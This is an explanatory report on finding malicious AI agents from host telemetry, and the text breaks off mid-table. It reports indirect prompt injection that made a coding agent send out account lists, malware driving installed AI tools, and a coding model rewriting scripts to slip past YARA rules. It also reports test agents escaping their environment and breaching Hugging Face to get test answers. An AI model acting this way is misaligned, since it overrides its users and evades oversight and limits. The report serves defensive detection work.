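# Detecting malicious AI agents that write and run new code on a computer

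## How an agent writes and runs code, and what the host records

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out on a computer. Many agents can write a program for a task, run it and then discard it. Programmers use them to edit code, install packages and run tests, and attackers have begun to use them too. A long-established way to protect computers is to recognise files that someone has already found to be malicious. This works less well against a program that an agent wrote a minute ago for a single victim, because nobody has seen that program before. A detector can still look at what the program does and what started it. The host, the computer on which the code runs, can record both, and detecting malicious agents there depends largely on reading those records correctly.

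### The agent loop

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers and found that some use the word for a single model with tools, while others use it for a team of models with planners, critics and a shared memory. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how a company can find agents that its staff run without approval, uses a definition that can be tested on a machine. It counts software as an agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a browser, the file system or a shell (the program that accepts typed commands). Both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines meet this definition.

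The model produces only text. OpenAI explains that on its own it "can only propose shell commands", so an ordinary program, called the harness or orchestrator, has to execute them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The harness first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note of the current folder and shell, and the user's request, then sends it to a model service. The reply contains either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until a reply contains no tool request.

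In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md. The model generates a shell command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's text to the next prompt, so the model can write a diagram that suits the file. One user request may lead to hundreds of such rounds.

The model sends new code in a tool request. The harness passes a one-line command straight to the shell. For anything longer, the model often supplies a whole script, which the harness saves as a file and runs. If the script fails, the model receives the error message and can write a corrected version. The corrected script is a different file from the first, although both serve the same purpose.

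Codex's standard shell tool starts new processes (running programs) on the local machine. The operating system can log each start with its time, the user account, the full command line and the parent process, which is the one that launched it. These records, together with records of file writes and network connections, are called telemetry. They have no field for who wrote a command. If the user had typed the same command into a terminal, the record would differ mainly in the parent process.

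The host records less about the agent's exchange with the model. Telemetry can show which process opened a connection, to what address and at what time. Encryption hides the user's request, whatever the agent has read since, and the model's reply, which contain the reasons for the agent's actions. Codex resends the conversation so far with every query, so a sensor that counted bytes would probably record uploads that grow each round until the harness condenses the history.

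Some agents leave fewer traces than this. Canale and Soulis point out that some tools, such as file edits and web requests, run inside the agent's own process and start no shell. A model that runs on the host receives requests on a local port and causes no outside traffic. Some providers run both the loop and the tools on their own servers, so the user's laptop holds no trace of the commands.

### Where the model and the loop sit

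A defender finds different things on a victim's host depending on which parts of the loop are there.

Model-calling malware is malicious software that requests code or decisions from a language model while it runs on the victim's host. The model usually runs elsewhere, often at a commercial service. PROMPTSTEAL, which steals documents and which Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists as "observed in operations", works this way. Telemetry can record nearly the whole sequence, in which an unfamiliar program starts, connects to a model service, launches commands and sends data out. Such malware may be simpler than a full agent. According to Google, PROMPTSTEAL runs the model's commands blindly and sends their output to the attacker. An agent would read the output and adjust its next step.

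An attacker-run agent stays on the attacker's side and sends commands and code to a host that the attacker has already compromised. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) mentions an espionage campaign of this general kind, disrupted in November 2025, in which the attackers had an agent orchestrate their techniques. The victim's host doesn't need to contact a model. It receives commands through the attacker's remote access, perhaps a stolen account or a hidden program that accepts instructions, so its telemetry should look much like that of a human intruder using the same access. Commands issued within seconds of each other might indicate an agent, but a human with a prepared script can work just as fast. Host records may therefore be enough to establish an intrusion but not to show whether a person or a model chose the steps. That distinction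 may not matter much to someone who only wants to stop the intrusion.

The third possibility is a hijacked agent, a legitimate agent on the host that an attacker uses for their own purposes. The attacker can do this just by placing instructions in text the agent will read, a method called indirect prompt injection. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a staged attack on a coding agent that had been asked to download and build a small project. The project's README file directed the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent then read the system's list of user accounts and sent it to a collection server, treating this as a step in the build. Malware can also start an agent directly. Google's report describes QUIETVAULT, a credential stealer that prompts AI command-line tools already on the host to search for further secrets.

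A hijacked agent looks almost entirely normal in the telemetry. The user installed the program, and it runs under the user's account and contacts its usual model service. If malware started the agent, an unfamiliar parent process may stand out. After a prompt injection, even the parent process is the usual one, and the difference is in what the agent reads and where it sends the result.

A connection to a model service is a poor test of malice. Malware that calls a model and hijacked agents both make such connections, but so do coding assistants in normal use. When the attacker uses their own agent, the connection may not appear on the victim's host at all. The address also does not always identify the service that the program reached. In Codex, the address is a setting that can point to any service that accepts the same form of request.

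### What defenders match against

A signature is a fixed pattern that identifies code already known to be malicious. It may be a sequence of bytes or a file hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes when the contents change. Signatures depend on attackers reusing code, so traditional ones fail against code that malware generates as it runs, according to SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay*.

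Most companies also run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their endpoints, meaning user machines and servers. EDR records activity on the host, raises alerts and can block actions. Much of its value against unknown code comes from behavioural rules, which fire on what a program does, regardless of what its code looks like or whether anyone has seen the file before. Canale and Soulis give two standard examples of such behaviour: a document editor starting a shell, and a process injecting code into another process.

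Defenders describe attacks in common terms using ATT&CK, which its maintainer, the American non-profit MITRE (2026), defines as a "knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques". A technique is a way of doing something, such as running a script. A tactic is the purpose behind it, described in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ATT&CK Tactics* as the "why" of a technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the version for company networks. That version also has 106 data components, the kinds of record in which a technique may show up, such as process creation and file access.

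ATT&CK predates AI agents, but there is some evidence that its categories cover their individual actions. The AI company Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compared their holders' actions with version 18 of the catalogue. All 13,873 recorded actions matched an existing category, Help Net Security reports. Anthropic could not find a category for an agent directing the attack as a whole, linking the steps together and changing course without a human. MITRE has since added techniques that concern AI. The match is mildly encouraging for detection on the host, because it suggests that agents mostly take steps defenders already know how to describe. But Anthropic observed these actions from the attacker's side, through its own service, and a step that is obvious in a conversation with a model may be much harder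 to recognise in a victim's telemetry.

### A backup or a theft

Suppose a coding tool on an employee's laptop starts an interpreter, a program that runs scripts. The interpreter contacts a model service, writes a script to a temporary folder and runs it. The script reads many documents, packs them into one archive and sends it to a remote address. The interpreter then deletes the script. The table matches each of these eight events to an ATT&CK data component, with two explanations.

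| Event | Kind of record | If it is a backup | If it is a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tool starts an interpreter | Process creation | The agent begins the user's task | The agent begins a task that an attacker slipped in |
| Interpreter contacts a model service | Network connection creation | It requests a backup script | It requests a script to collect documents |
| Interpreter writes a script to a temporary folder | File creation | Working copy | Working copy |
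| Interpreter runs the script | Script execution | The backup starts | The collection starts |
| Script reads many documents | File access | Files to keep safe | Files to steal |
| Script packs them into an archive | File creation | One file is easier to upload | One file is easier to upload |
| Script sends the archive to a remote address | Network connection creation | The user's storage provider | The attacker's server |
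| Interpreter deletes the script | File deletion | Tidying up | Removing evidence |

This sequence of events can be innocent or malicious. An employee who is about to hand in a laptop might ask the agent to save all documents to an online store, and the agent, finding no backup program, might write a script to do it. The agent might instead be following hidden instructions in a web page it has read. The sequence would also fit malware that calls a model if an unfamiliar program appeared in place of the coding tool. An agent run by an attacker could produce every event in the sequence except the contact with the model service.

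Permissions do not distinguish the two cases. An agent acts with the rights of the user who runs it. That user is allowed to read those documents and send files over the network, so the operating system allows each step whatever its purpose.

ATT&CK does not separate them either. An analyst could file running the script under the tactic Execution, reading and packing the files under Collection, and the upload under Exfiltration. But each tactic describes an adversary's purpose, so an analyst who applies these labels has already decided that there is an adversary. Deleting the script to hide something would once have counted as Defense Evasion. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April split that tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, and the deletion would presumably now count as Stealth. A program that deletes its script to clean up after itself leaves the same record, but ATT&CK has no category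 for that deletion.

Zheng and colleagues write that a monitor that follows only system activity cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one, and that without the model's instructions the stream of events is "meaningless noise". The first claim holds for the table above. The second goes too far, because ordinary telemetry also contains details that the table leaves out, such as the exact remote address and the file names, and older records may show whether this laptop has ever sent anything to that address before. Finding the details that matter is still laborious. The staged attack on a coding agent, a single small build task, produced 521 events, and a real recording would mix the eight events in the table with many more.

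To tell the backup from the theft, it would help to know who controls the remote address and whether the employee has used the agent for this kind of job before. It would help more to know what the employee asked for and what the agent read between receiving that request and writing the script. Ordinary records can supply the address and the history of earlier transfers, although the address alone may not reveal its owner. The request and the text the agent read after it pass through the encrypted conversation with the model, which most host sensors do not record.

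## What attacks by AI agents have left on hosts

Since 2025, security companies have published cases of model-calling malware, attacker-run agents and hijacked agents. Defenders can learn more from some cases than others, depending on what evidence investigators had. In some cases they had records from a victim's host, but in others they had only a copy of the malware or files from a server that the attacker had left open to the internet.

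### Malware that calls a model

The table covers four families of malware that call a model. In each, the author wrote most of the program in advance and left one part to the model.

| Family | Left to the model | Fixed in advance | Where researchers saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the malware's own script | Decoy installer, access key, instructions for each rewrite | Test samples |
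| PROMPTSTEAL, also called LAMEHUG | One-line Windows commands | Prompts, folder for the stolen files | Live attacks |
| HONESTCUE | Source code of a small downloader | Prompts, the code that compiles and runs the reply | Samples, probably a proof of concept |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | A choice from a menu | The menu, the rule for ties | A sample with placeholder keys |

In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified PROMPTFLUX, a Windows script that opens a decoy installer to hide its other activity. One version periodically queries Google's Gemini model for code that antivirus software would miss, and saves the replies to a file named thinking_robot_log.txt in the temporary folder. The malware's author had disabled the function that would have replaced the script with the model's code. Another version prompts Gemini to rewrite the whole script every hour. Each rewrite must keep the access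 key and the instructions for the next rewrite, or the cycle would end. The malware saves new versions in the Startup folder, from which Windows launches programs when a user logs in. The script's text could therefore change every hour, but the host would still record much the same events, such as a script contacting Gemini and writing a file to the Startup folder. Google considered the samples unfinished and found that they could not yet compromise a device.

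PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group saw query a language model in a live operation. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. The program poses as an image generator. While the user answers its questions about pictures, it sends fixed prompts to a coding model through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One prompt requests commands that save details of the computer and its network to a text file. Another requests commands that copy documents from the user's Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders. Both prompts specify C:\Programdata\info as the destination. The model can word the commands differently each time, but the host should still show a burst of system queries, many copied documents and a folder with that name. The malware's author can change the folder name, so it may not appear in later versions.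 Google has already seen newer samples that reach the attacker's server in a different way.

HONESTCUE is malware that uses Gemini to write a complete program. Google Threat Intelligence Group first saw samples in September 2025 and described them in February 2026. The malware sends Gemini a fixed prompt, receives C# source code, compiles it with a legitimate Microsoft component and runs the result in memory. The new program then downloads and starts another piece of malware. The published prompts suggest that this method sometimes leaves a payload (the part of an attack that does the harm) on the disk, although Google says it leaves none. One prompt is for a program that saves the download as a temporary file and starts it as a new process, and telemetry can record both events. Another is for a program that loads the download into memory and writes no files. A sensor would then depend more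 on the network connections, first to Gemini and then to the server that holds the download.

A single account submitted the HONESTCUE samples to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products. Google suspects that one developer or a small group was still trying out the idea. The February analysis reproduces the C# prompts, so it is a better source on HONESTCUE than Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 summary, which attributes PROMPTFLUX's script rewriting to HONESTCUE.

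CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program, has AI models choose its next action but not write any code. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found it by searching file metadata for signs of AI use. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, the program gives DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini the same three options, which are to steal data, inject code or set up persistence (arrange to survive a restart). It carries out the option with the most votes and breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. The attacker therefore needs no command server, whose address defenders could block. The copy that Talos examined had placeholder access keys and a dummy address for its reports, and Talos never saw it run against a target, so its traces on a host can only be inferred. An unfamiliar program that contacted four model providers in a row would probably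 stand out in an ordinary office.

The Android malware PROMPTSPY is closer to a full agent. Google Threat Intelligence Group explains that it sends Gemini a description of the buttons and text on the phone's screen, receives an action such as a tap or a swipe with its coordinates, and performs it. Gemini responds to what is on the screen, but it still only selects from gestures the malware can already perform.

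### Agents on the attacker's side

Live attacks provide much more evidence about attacker-run agents. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026, according to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026), a news account of the research. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports that the agents used standard tools and left "distinct operational traces". In every campaign, the attackers first exploited a vulnerable web application to plant a web shell, a script that lets an outsider run commands on a web server. A person then set the goal, such as reaching the payment system, and the agent chose and ran the commands.

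Faisal reports that the median gap between commands fell from 23.9 seconds while a person was in control to 1.4 seconds once the agent took over. In one attack, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 active minutes. A prepared script can be as fast, but most scripts don't adapt much to the conditions on the host. One agent tried five ways of gaining higher privileges, one after another, and compiled its own exploit on the victim's machine when ready-made programs failed. A fast series of commands that changes in response to errors is better evidence of an agent than speed alone.

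The agents' scripts contained long explanatory comments and section headers set between equals signs. In more than half of the campaigns, investigators could also read notes that explained, step by step, what the agent was doing and why. A sensor that records full command lines or the text of scripts could capture these traces. They suggest that a language model wrote the code, but not necessarily that an attacker was behind it, because a coding assistant may comment its work in the same way. Later agents may not leave these traces, since the attack does not depend on them.

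In one campaign, according to Faisal, an agent put web shells in more than 40 places on a Windows server within 26 minutes but used only five variants. If the copies of each variant were identical, a defender who found one could have used its hash to find the other copies of that variant.

Unit 42 described a different set of traces in September 2026, after an intrusion into a company's network. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*, the attacker broke in through a public web service, and agents then mapped the internal systems and searched code repositories for passwords. Several agents worked in parallel and used structured files to pass information between sessions. @IT's *2週間の侵入作業を10時間未満に圧縮 AIエージェント“フル活用”の攻撃の全貌*, a Japanese report on the same case, lists further signs: Markdown files, Python caches, logins that failed and then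 succeeded moments later, and surges in AI model use from unexpected accounts. The attacker also left a document of about 80 pages describing the company's security weaknesses.

Markdown notes and Python caches are weak signs by themselves because ordinary software development also produces them. They would be stronger evidence on a server where nobody writes code than on a programmer's laptop. The surge in model use could be more informative. The attacker used stolen cloud keys to query the victim's own AI models, so the victim's records could contain some of the agent's exchange with a model.

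Another attacker ran the agents on a victim's own systems. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in the second quarter of 2026. The attacker set up several cooperating agents in a compromised organisation's cloud and used them to steal thousands of credentials from third parties in under six hours. The traffic came from the victim's legitimate addresses, which helped to disguise it from outsiders. But because the agents ran in the victim's cloud, the victim had a chance to record their files, processes and commands.

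By the autumn, attackers had also begun using agent frameworks that developers had published for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* summarises a Google report of 16 November 2026 on this trend. ARTEX has drawn the most attention of these frameworks. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, health care and other sectors. According to an FBI post reproduced in The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026), the time from first targeting to privileged access was under three hours.

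*Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes ARTEX, which uses one database to store a map of the target's systems and a record of every goal, step and weakness found so far. A planner agent reads that record and issues a task, a worker agent carries it out with real tools, and the results go back into the database for the planner to use next. A victim's host would normally record the worker's commands but not the plan behind them. In October and early November 2026, Amazon obtained a rare view of the planning by running decoy servers that imitated model services. Attackers' agents sent these servers requests containing records of their own campaigns.

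Google's main finding about such frameworks is that they currently "trade stealth for velocity". Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that they leave plenty of evidence, including recognisable identifiers and traces in code. They can also generate a payload on demand and use it only once, so a defender may not recognise the payload but may still notice the activity around it. Google has already deployed rules that look for ARTEX's behaviour and for unusual volumes of activity.

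The same Google report covers exploit_agent, a framework that analysts found on a server its operator had left exposed. According to Help Net Security, the framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch, looks for the flaw that the patch fixed, then writes and runs an exploit without human involvement. The server also held victims' data and scripts for guessing passwords and planting web shells. The discovery was a change from September, when Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline on real targets. TechRadar's headline, *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, goes further than the evidence. Google documented that attackers had automated finding and exploiting flaws, but it still expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to be three to six months away.

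### Legitimate agents turned against their users

Attackers have also used AI tools that their victims had installed. QUIETVAULT, the credential stealer that prompts such tools to look for secrets, was used in attacks in 2025. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, it also steals tokens (digital keys) for GitHub and NPM, two services on which programmers share code, and publishes what it steals in a public GitHub repository that it creates. The attacker supplies the JavaScript code and the prompt, and the AI tool works out how to search each machine. Uploads to GitHub are routine on a programmer's computer, so the unfamiliar script that starts the AI tool may be a clearer sign of an attack than the upload.

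A suspected North Korean group, which Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, posed as recruiters to get into cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe, Help Net Security reports. Its members then edited settings files in the companies' code repositories so that starting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would download SOMBERMEME, a backdoor program that gives an attacker continuing access. The group also named its access tokens after Microsoft's Copilot assistant to make them look routine.

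The first trace of this attack is an edit to a text file in a folder where programmers routinely edit text files. The download should be easier to notice, because Claude Code, or a process it starts, would fetch a program from an address unrelated to the user's work. The setting alone was enough to trigger the download, so the language model probably played no part. A monitor that examined only the model's replies could have missed the download.

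Both live attacks began after the attacker had gained some access, through malware in one case and a compromised company in the other. The staged attack that Zheng and colleagues describe relied instead on instructions hidden in a web page. The live attacks are easier for a host sensor to detect in this respect, because something outside the agent changed first.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to obtain the solutions to the test. The test was meant to measure how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws, and the company had switched off its usual safeguards for it. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by researchers who analysed files from the breach, refers to a single agent. However, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models,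 reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

Hugging Face's security team detected and contained the intrusion. It later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over a campaign of roughly 108 hours, an average of almost three a minute. The reconstruction needed both the company's own logs and logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base, so an investigator may have a lot to read.

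The agents also left evidence in Hugging Face repositories, where they stored tools and stolen files. Two of the repositories were public. The researchers catalogued 544 objects there and retrieved 510. These included the source code of tools from dozens of separately named families, four systems for controlling compromised machines, and the output of commands the agents had run. The uploads took less than nine hours. The files also included a live cloud credential, which anyone watching the repositories at the time could have used.

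These files show that agents can write a great deal of code in a single intrusion, but reveal less about why the agents wrote it. One tool searched Hugging Face's systems for the name of the test, which fits the explanation that the agents wanted to cheat. Others listed everything in a cloud account or tried to open a database, with no obvious connection to cheating. SC Media's researchers concluded that nothing in the files distinguished this toolkit from one that an attacker with much broader aims would use.

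### How much of this is new

Much of the code in these cases is new in the sense that nobody has seen the same file before, but what it does is mostly familiar. The intrusion that Unit 42 described in September involved more than 50 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, and eSecurity Planet reports that the methods were "not especially novel". The agents in the summer campaigns relied on known flaws and open-source tools, although one compiled its own exploit. Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, also considers the attackers' underlying methods largely unchanged.

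Some attacks have gone beyond standard tools and known flaws. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found a previously unknown flaw in the software that was supposed to limit their internet access. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had prepared an exploit for another unknown flaw, which let someone with a valid password skip the second step of a login. Google believes they developed the exploit with AI. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) analyses a campaign that used custom malware, but custom malware can still use old methods, and the campaign also involved web shells and credential theft. The unknown flaws are stronger counterexamples. But after an attacker uses such a flaw to get past a barrier, their next actions can still create processes, files and connections that a host records.

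Speed has changed more than technique. Unit 42 put the September intrusion at under ten hours and estimated that a human operator would have needed about two weeks, @IT reports, though nobody gave a human team the same job to test this. The shorter gap between commands in the summer campaigns was measured. A faster agent produces more records in a given time, which gives a detector more to work with but leaves defenders less time to react. At 800 commands in 140 minutes, an agent would run nearly 60 in the ten minutes that an analyst might take to open an alert.

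The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes a campaign in which a Chinese-speaking attacker sent a single instruction to an agent running on the DeepSeek model. The agent searched for exposed servers, downloaded public exploits and tried a different flaw when the first one didn't work. None of its autonomous attacks succeeded, because the targets lacked the settings that the exploits required. The attacker did break into some systems by hand, although Unit 42 gives inconsistent counts of those successes. In IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, Piazza says that most of the AI attacks his team sees are "not very successful".

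Unit 42 learned of that campaign because the agent mistakenly started a web server in its own home folder, which exposed its keys, target lists and session logs. Exposed servers also led Google to exploit_agent and to Recon, a framework for managing stolen credentials. Recon's files included AGENTS.md and a folder named memory. HONESTCUE was found through samples on a public scanning service. All this evidence came from the attackers' carelessness or testing, so it gives little indication of whether a sensor on a victim's host would have raised an alarm.

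Published cases include only attacks that somebody caught. Noisy agents are easier to catch, so the finding that current frameworks give up stealth for speed may partly reflect which attacks were detected. Nobody knows how many quieter ones went unnoticed. Google expects agents to become stealthier as the frameworks and the models behind them improve. A detector that looks for section headers and bursts of commands would work against many of the agents researchers caught in 2026, but could do much worse against later ones.

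## Why signatures struggle with newly written code, and where they still work

How well a file-inspecting detector works on new code depends on what it compares. Security products usually combine several methods, and a code change that defeats one may not affect another.

### Four ways to judge a file without running it

Static detection examines a file's contents without running it. Suppose the earlier script, which could have been a backup or a theft, was a theft. An analyst recovers a copy from the first victim's laptop, and the attacker's agent then writes another script for the next victim.

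A file hash is the strictest test. The scanner feeds all of the file's bytes into a function such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit number, and looks that number up in a list of hashes of malicious files. Two different files almost never share a hash, so false alarms are rare. But adding one space to a comment produces an unrelated hash, so the first script's hash can detect the second script only if the two are identical.

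A byte-pattern rule checks for particular parts of a file. Analysts often write such rules in YARA, a language for describing text and byte patterns. A rule lists patterns and a condition that combines them, such as requiring A and either B or C. For the theft script, A might be the attacker's address, and B and C two common upload commands. The rule still matches if everything else in the file changes. It fails if the new script has a different address or assembles the address only as it runs. The analyst could drop A to catch more variants, but the rule would then also match many backup scripts.

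A fuzzy hash measures how much of a file has stayed the same. The program ssdeep, for example, cuts a file into pieces at points that depend on the content, hashes each piece and joins the short results into one string. An inserted line changes the result for its own piece and perhaps a neighbouring one, leaving the rest of the string unchanged. A scanner can then score the similarity of two files from 0 to 100 and flag those above a threshold. This works well against small edits, but a script that does the same job with different code throughout may score 0.

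A trained static classifier can detect an attack without an earlier copy of it. Its developers collect many files labeled malicious or benign and turn each into a list of features, such as the functions it uses and the text it contains. They then train a model to predict the label from the features. The model can catch new malware that resembles old malware, even if the two share no long stretch of code. It misses malware whose features look more like those of benign software. That could easily happen with the theft script, since a backup script may contain much the same code.

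Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, studied detectors on a related problem. They had coding models write malicious tools (small add-on programs that an AI agent can call). An automatic checker kept only tools that worked and differed in structure from earlier ones, leaving 1,300 stand-alone tools, 100 for each of 13 malicious behaviours such as stealing credentials or encrypting files. The researchers also hid malicious functions in 5,727 real tools and set aside 4,846 benign ones for comparison. They then tested VirusTotal, two general code analysers and three scanners made for agent tools.

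Hu and colleagues found high rates of both misses and false alarms. A lack of up-to-date signatures would cause detectors to miss new malicious tools, but it should not cause them to flag benign ones. The combination suggests that malicious and ordinary tools are hard to tell apart by inspecting their code, at least with the methods tested.

### What one captured copy is worth

A signature comes after the first attack because defenders must obtain a copy of the malware, find a pattern in it and distribute a rule. The rule protects later victims only if the pattern recurs. If an attacker has N victims, defenders issue the rule after the kth, and a fraction r of the later copies contains the pattern, the rule can protect at most r(N − k) victims. For example, a rule issued after the tenth of 1,000 victims can protect up to 990 if every victim receives the same file, but none if the attacker's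 agent writes new code for each victim and the pattern never recurs.

Until recently, r was often high. *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (Roedig, Murphy et al., 2026) attributes the success of static detection largely to attackers' habit of building malware from existing toolkits, such as Metasploit and Cobalt Strike. Reuse saves attackers time and requires less skill, but it also gives their programs recognisable parts.

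Attackers still reuse a lot of code. In Help Net Security's *Mapping the malware blast radius a single alert won't show you* (2026), Mike Wiacek, founder of the security company Stairwell, describes a search that began with 19,418 malware samples from 1,085 public reports. The search found 46,594 related malicious files that the reports had not included, or 2.4 for each published sample. A defender who had only the published hashes would have missed them. Stairwell found them through shared code, similar lists of imported functions and other signals.

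Stairwell sells a product that performs such searches, and its method is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure. The search also could not measure how much malware shares nothing with earlier samples, because it would not find those files. Still, the figure is consistent with the campaign in which an agent that could have written a new web shell every time used only five variants.

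### When there is no file to scan

Scripts are also difficult for signatures because an interpreter such as Python or PowerShell can receive a short script on its command line, or over a network connection, and run it without saving it to disk. The only program file on the disk is then the legitimate interpreter. A hash of PowerShell would match the same version on every other Windows computer.

Attackers were running malicious code in memory before they had AI agents. Cisco Talos' *UAT-11795 deploys novel Starland RAT and bespoke WLDR C2 implant* describes a Russian-speaking group that has attacked users in the United States and Europe since at least June 2025. One of its tools, the WLDR agent, is ordinary remote-control malware, not an AI agent. It is a PowerShell program that stays in memory, exchanges encrypted messages with the attacker's server and runs further payloads. HONESTCUE also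 runs code in memory, but it compiles that code from source that a model writes during the attack.

YARA rules work on the memory of a running process as well as on files, but the scan must happen while the code is in memory, and a short script may finish in under a second. Many agents save their longer scripts to files before running them, so a scanner that checks each new file has a chance to examine them. A nightly scan would miss a script that the agent had already deleted.

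### Why no detector can be right about every program

Better scanners could reduce these problems, but no scanner can be perfect. The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in *Computer Viruses* (1984) that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself.

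Cohen's proof starts by supposing that such a detector, D, exists. D accepts any program, always finishes and always gives the right answer. A programmer could then write a program P that contains D and applies it to P itself:

- if D's answer is "virus", P stops and infects nothing;
- if D's answer is "not a virus", P infects another program.

In the first case, D misclassifies a harmless program as a virus, and in the second, it misclassifies a virus as harmless. Both errors contradict the assumption that D is always right, so no such detector can exist. Cohen also concluded that no detector can always recognise an evolved form of a known virus, which is what a signature for a changing family of malware has to do.

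This result rules out a detector that never errs on any possible program, but it does not establish how often a detector must err on the programs that people actually write and run. A detector can avoid one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Flagging every program catches all viruses but makes the detector useless, while flagging only exact copies of known viruses causes almost no false alarms but misses everything new. Practical detectors lie between these extremes, and only tests can establish how well a given one performs.

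Cohen also listed detection by behaviour among the undecidable problems, so the proof gives no reason to prefer watching what programs do over inspecting their code. P behaves harmlessly or harmfully depending on the detector's answer, whether the detector reached that answer by reading P's code or by predicting its actions.

P is artificial, but a real attacker can achieve something similar without putting a detector inside the malware. An attacker with a copy of the defender's scanner can test a file before using it and discard any version the scanner flags. The Cork experiment gave an AI coding tool this advantage.

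### Seven scripts with one purpose

Attackers often use malicious shell scripts, which are lists of commands for the shell, against routers, cameras and other small Linux devices. Roedig and colleagues at University College Cork had Cursor, an AI coding tool, write a shell script that finds a folder named /opt/secret, packs it into a compressed archive and sends the archive to a web server on port 8888 of the same machine. The folder stood in for sensitive data.

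Cursor also wrote the defences. Its first YARA rule looked for the folder's name together with signs of an upload command, and it caught the script. Cursor then wrote a second script that did the same job without matching the rule, and extended the rules to catch that script too. It repeated this process five more times, for a total of seven scripts. Each of the six new scripts got past the existing rules until Cursor updated them to catch it.

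The researchers then ran the scripts under strace, a Linux tool that logs a program's requests to the operating system. In all seven runs, the archiving program tar started, it opened the secret folder, and a process connected to port 8888. The team also wrote two rules for Falco, an open-source tool that checks events like these as they occur. One rule fired when an unapproved program read a file in the folder, and the other when a process connected to the port. Both rules fired for every script, even though each script used a different program to send the archive.

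This is good evidence that code can be reworded without changing its behaviour, but the experiment exaggerates the advantage of behavioural rules. Cursor had to get each new script past the YARA rules but did not have to evade Falco. A fair test would have let it adapt to both. The Falco rules also named the exact folder and port, which a defender would rarely know in advance. A theft from another folder to another port would have triggered neither rule.

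The YARA rules were also unusually easy to defeat. Roedig and colleagues acknowledge that the rules were narrow and that a human analyst would probably have written more general ones. The paper prints the first and last scripts in full, and they share several identical lines, including one that displays the message "Cleaned up temporary file". A rule based on a few of those lines would have caught both scripts, but it might also have flagged many harmless scripts with similar lines, and an attacker who knew of the rule could have removed the lines it matched.

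The researchers did not test either detector on benign programs, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate. An ordinary backup of the same folder to the same server should trigger both Falco rules. Falco evaluates each event separately, so a single rule cannot require that a process first read the folder and then open a connection. The researchers linked those events by hand, based on how close together in time they occurred.

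All seven scripts read files and send them somewhere, which any program that steals files must do, however its code is written. Using tar is less essential because, as the researchers note, a script could pack the files in another way.

### What changes when a model rewrites the same program

Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, studied more programs and reached a conclusion more favourable to signatures. They had Anthropic's commercial model Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 programs that steal files from a test folder. Each program had four modules written in Lua. One finds the files, one encrypts them, one sends them, and the last loads the other three and runs them in order.

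For 100 of the programs, the model received only a description of what the code had to do. For the other 100, it was also told to depart from earlier versions. A separate instance of the model wrote tests for the first three modules. An ordinary program checked the finished payload by decrypting the files that had arrived at a dummy server and comparing them with the originals. The results include only payloads that passed this check, so they show how much working programs varied.

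To compare two versions of a module, the researchers turned each into a tree that represents the code's structure. They counted the fewest changes that would turn one tree into the other, then divided by the number of nodes in the larger tree. The result is 0 for identical structures and never more than 1. The table gives the average over all pairs.

| Module | Only the task described | Told to differ |
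|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 |
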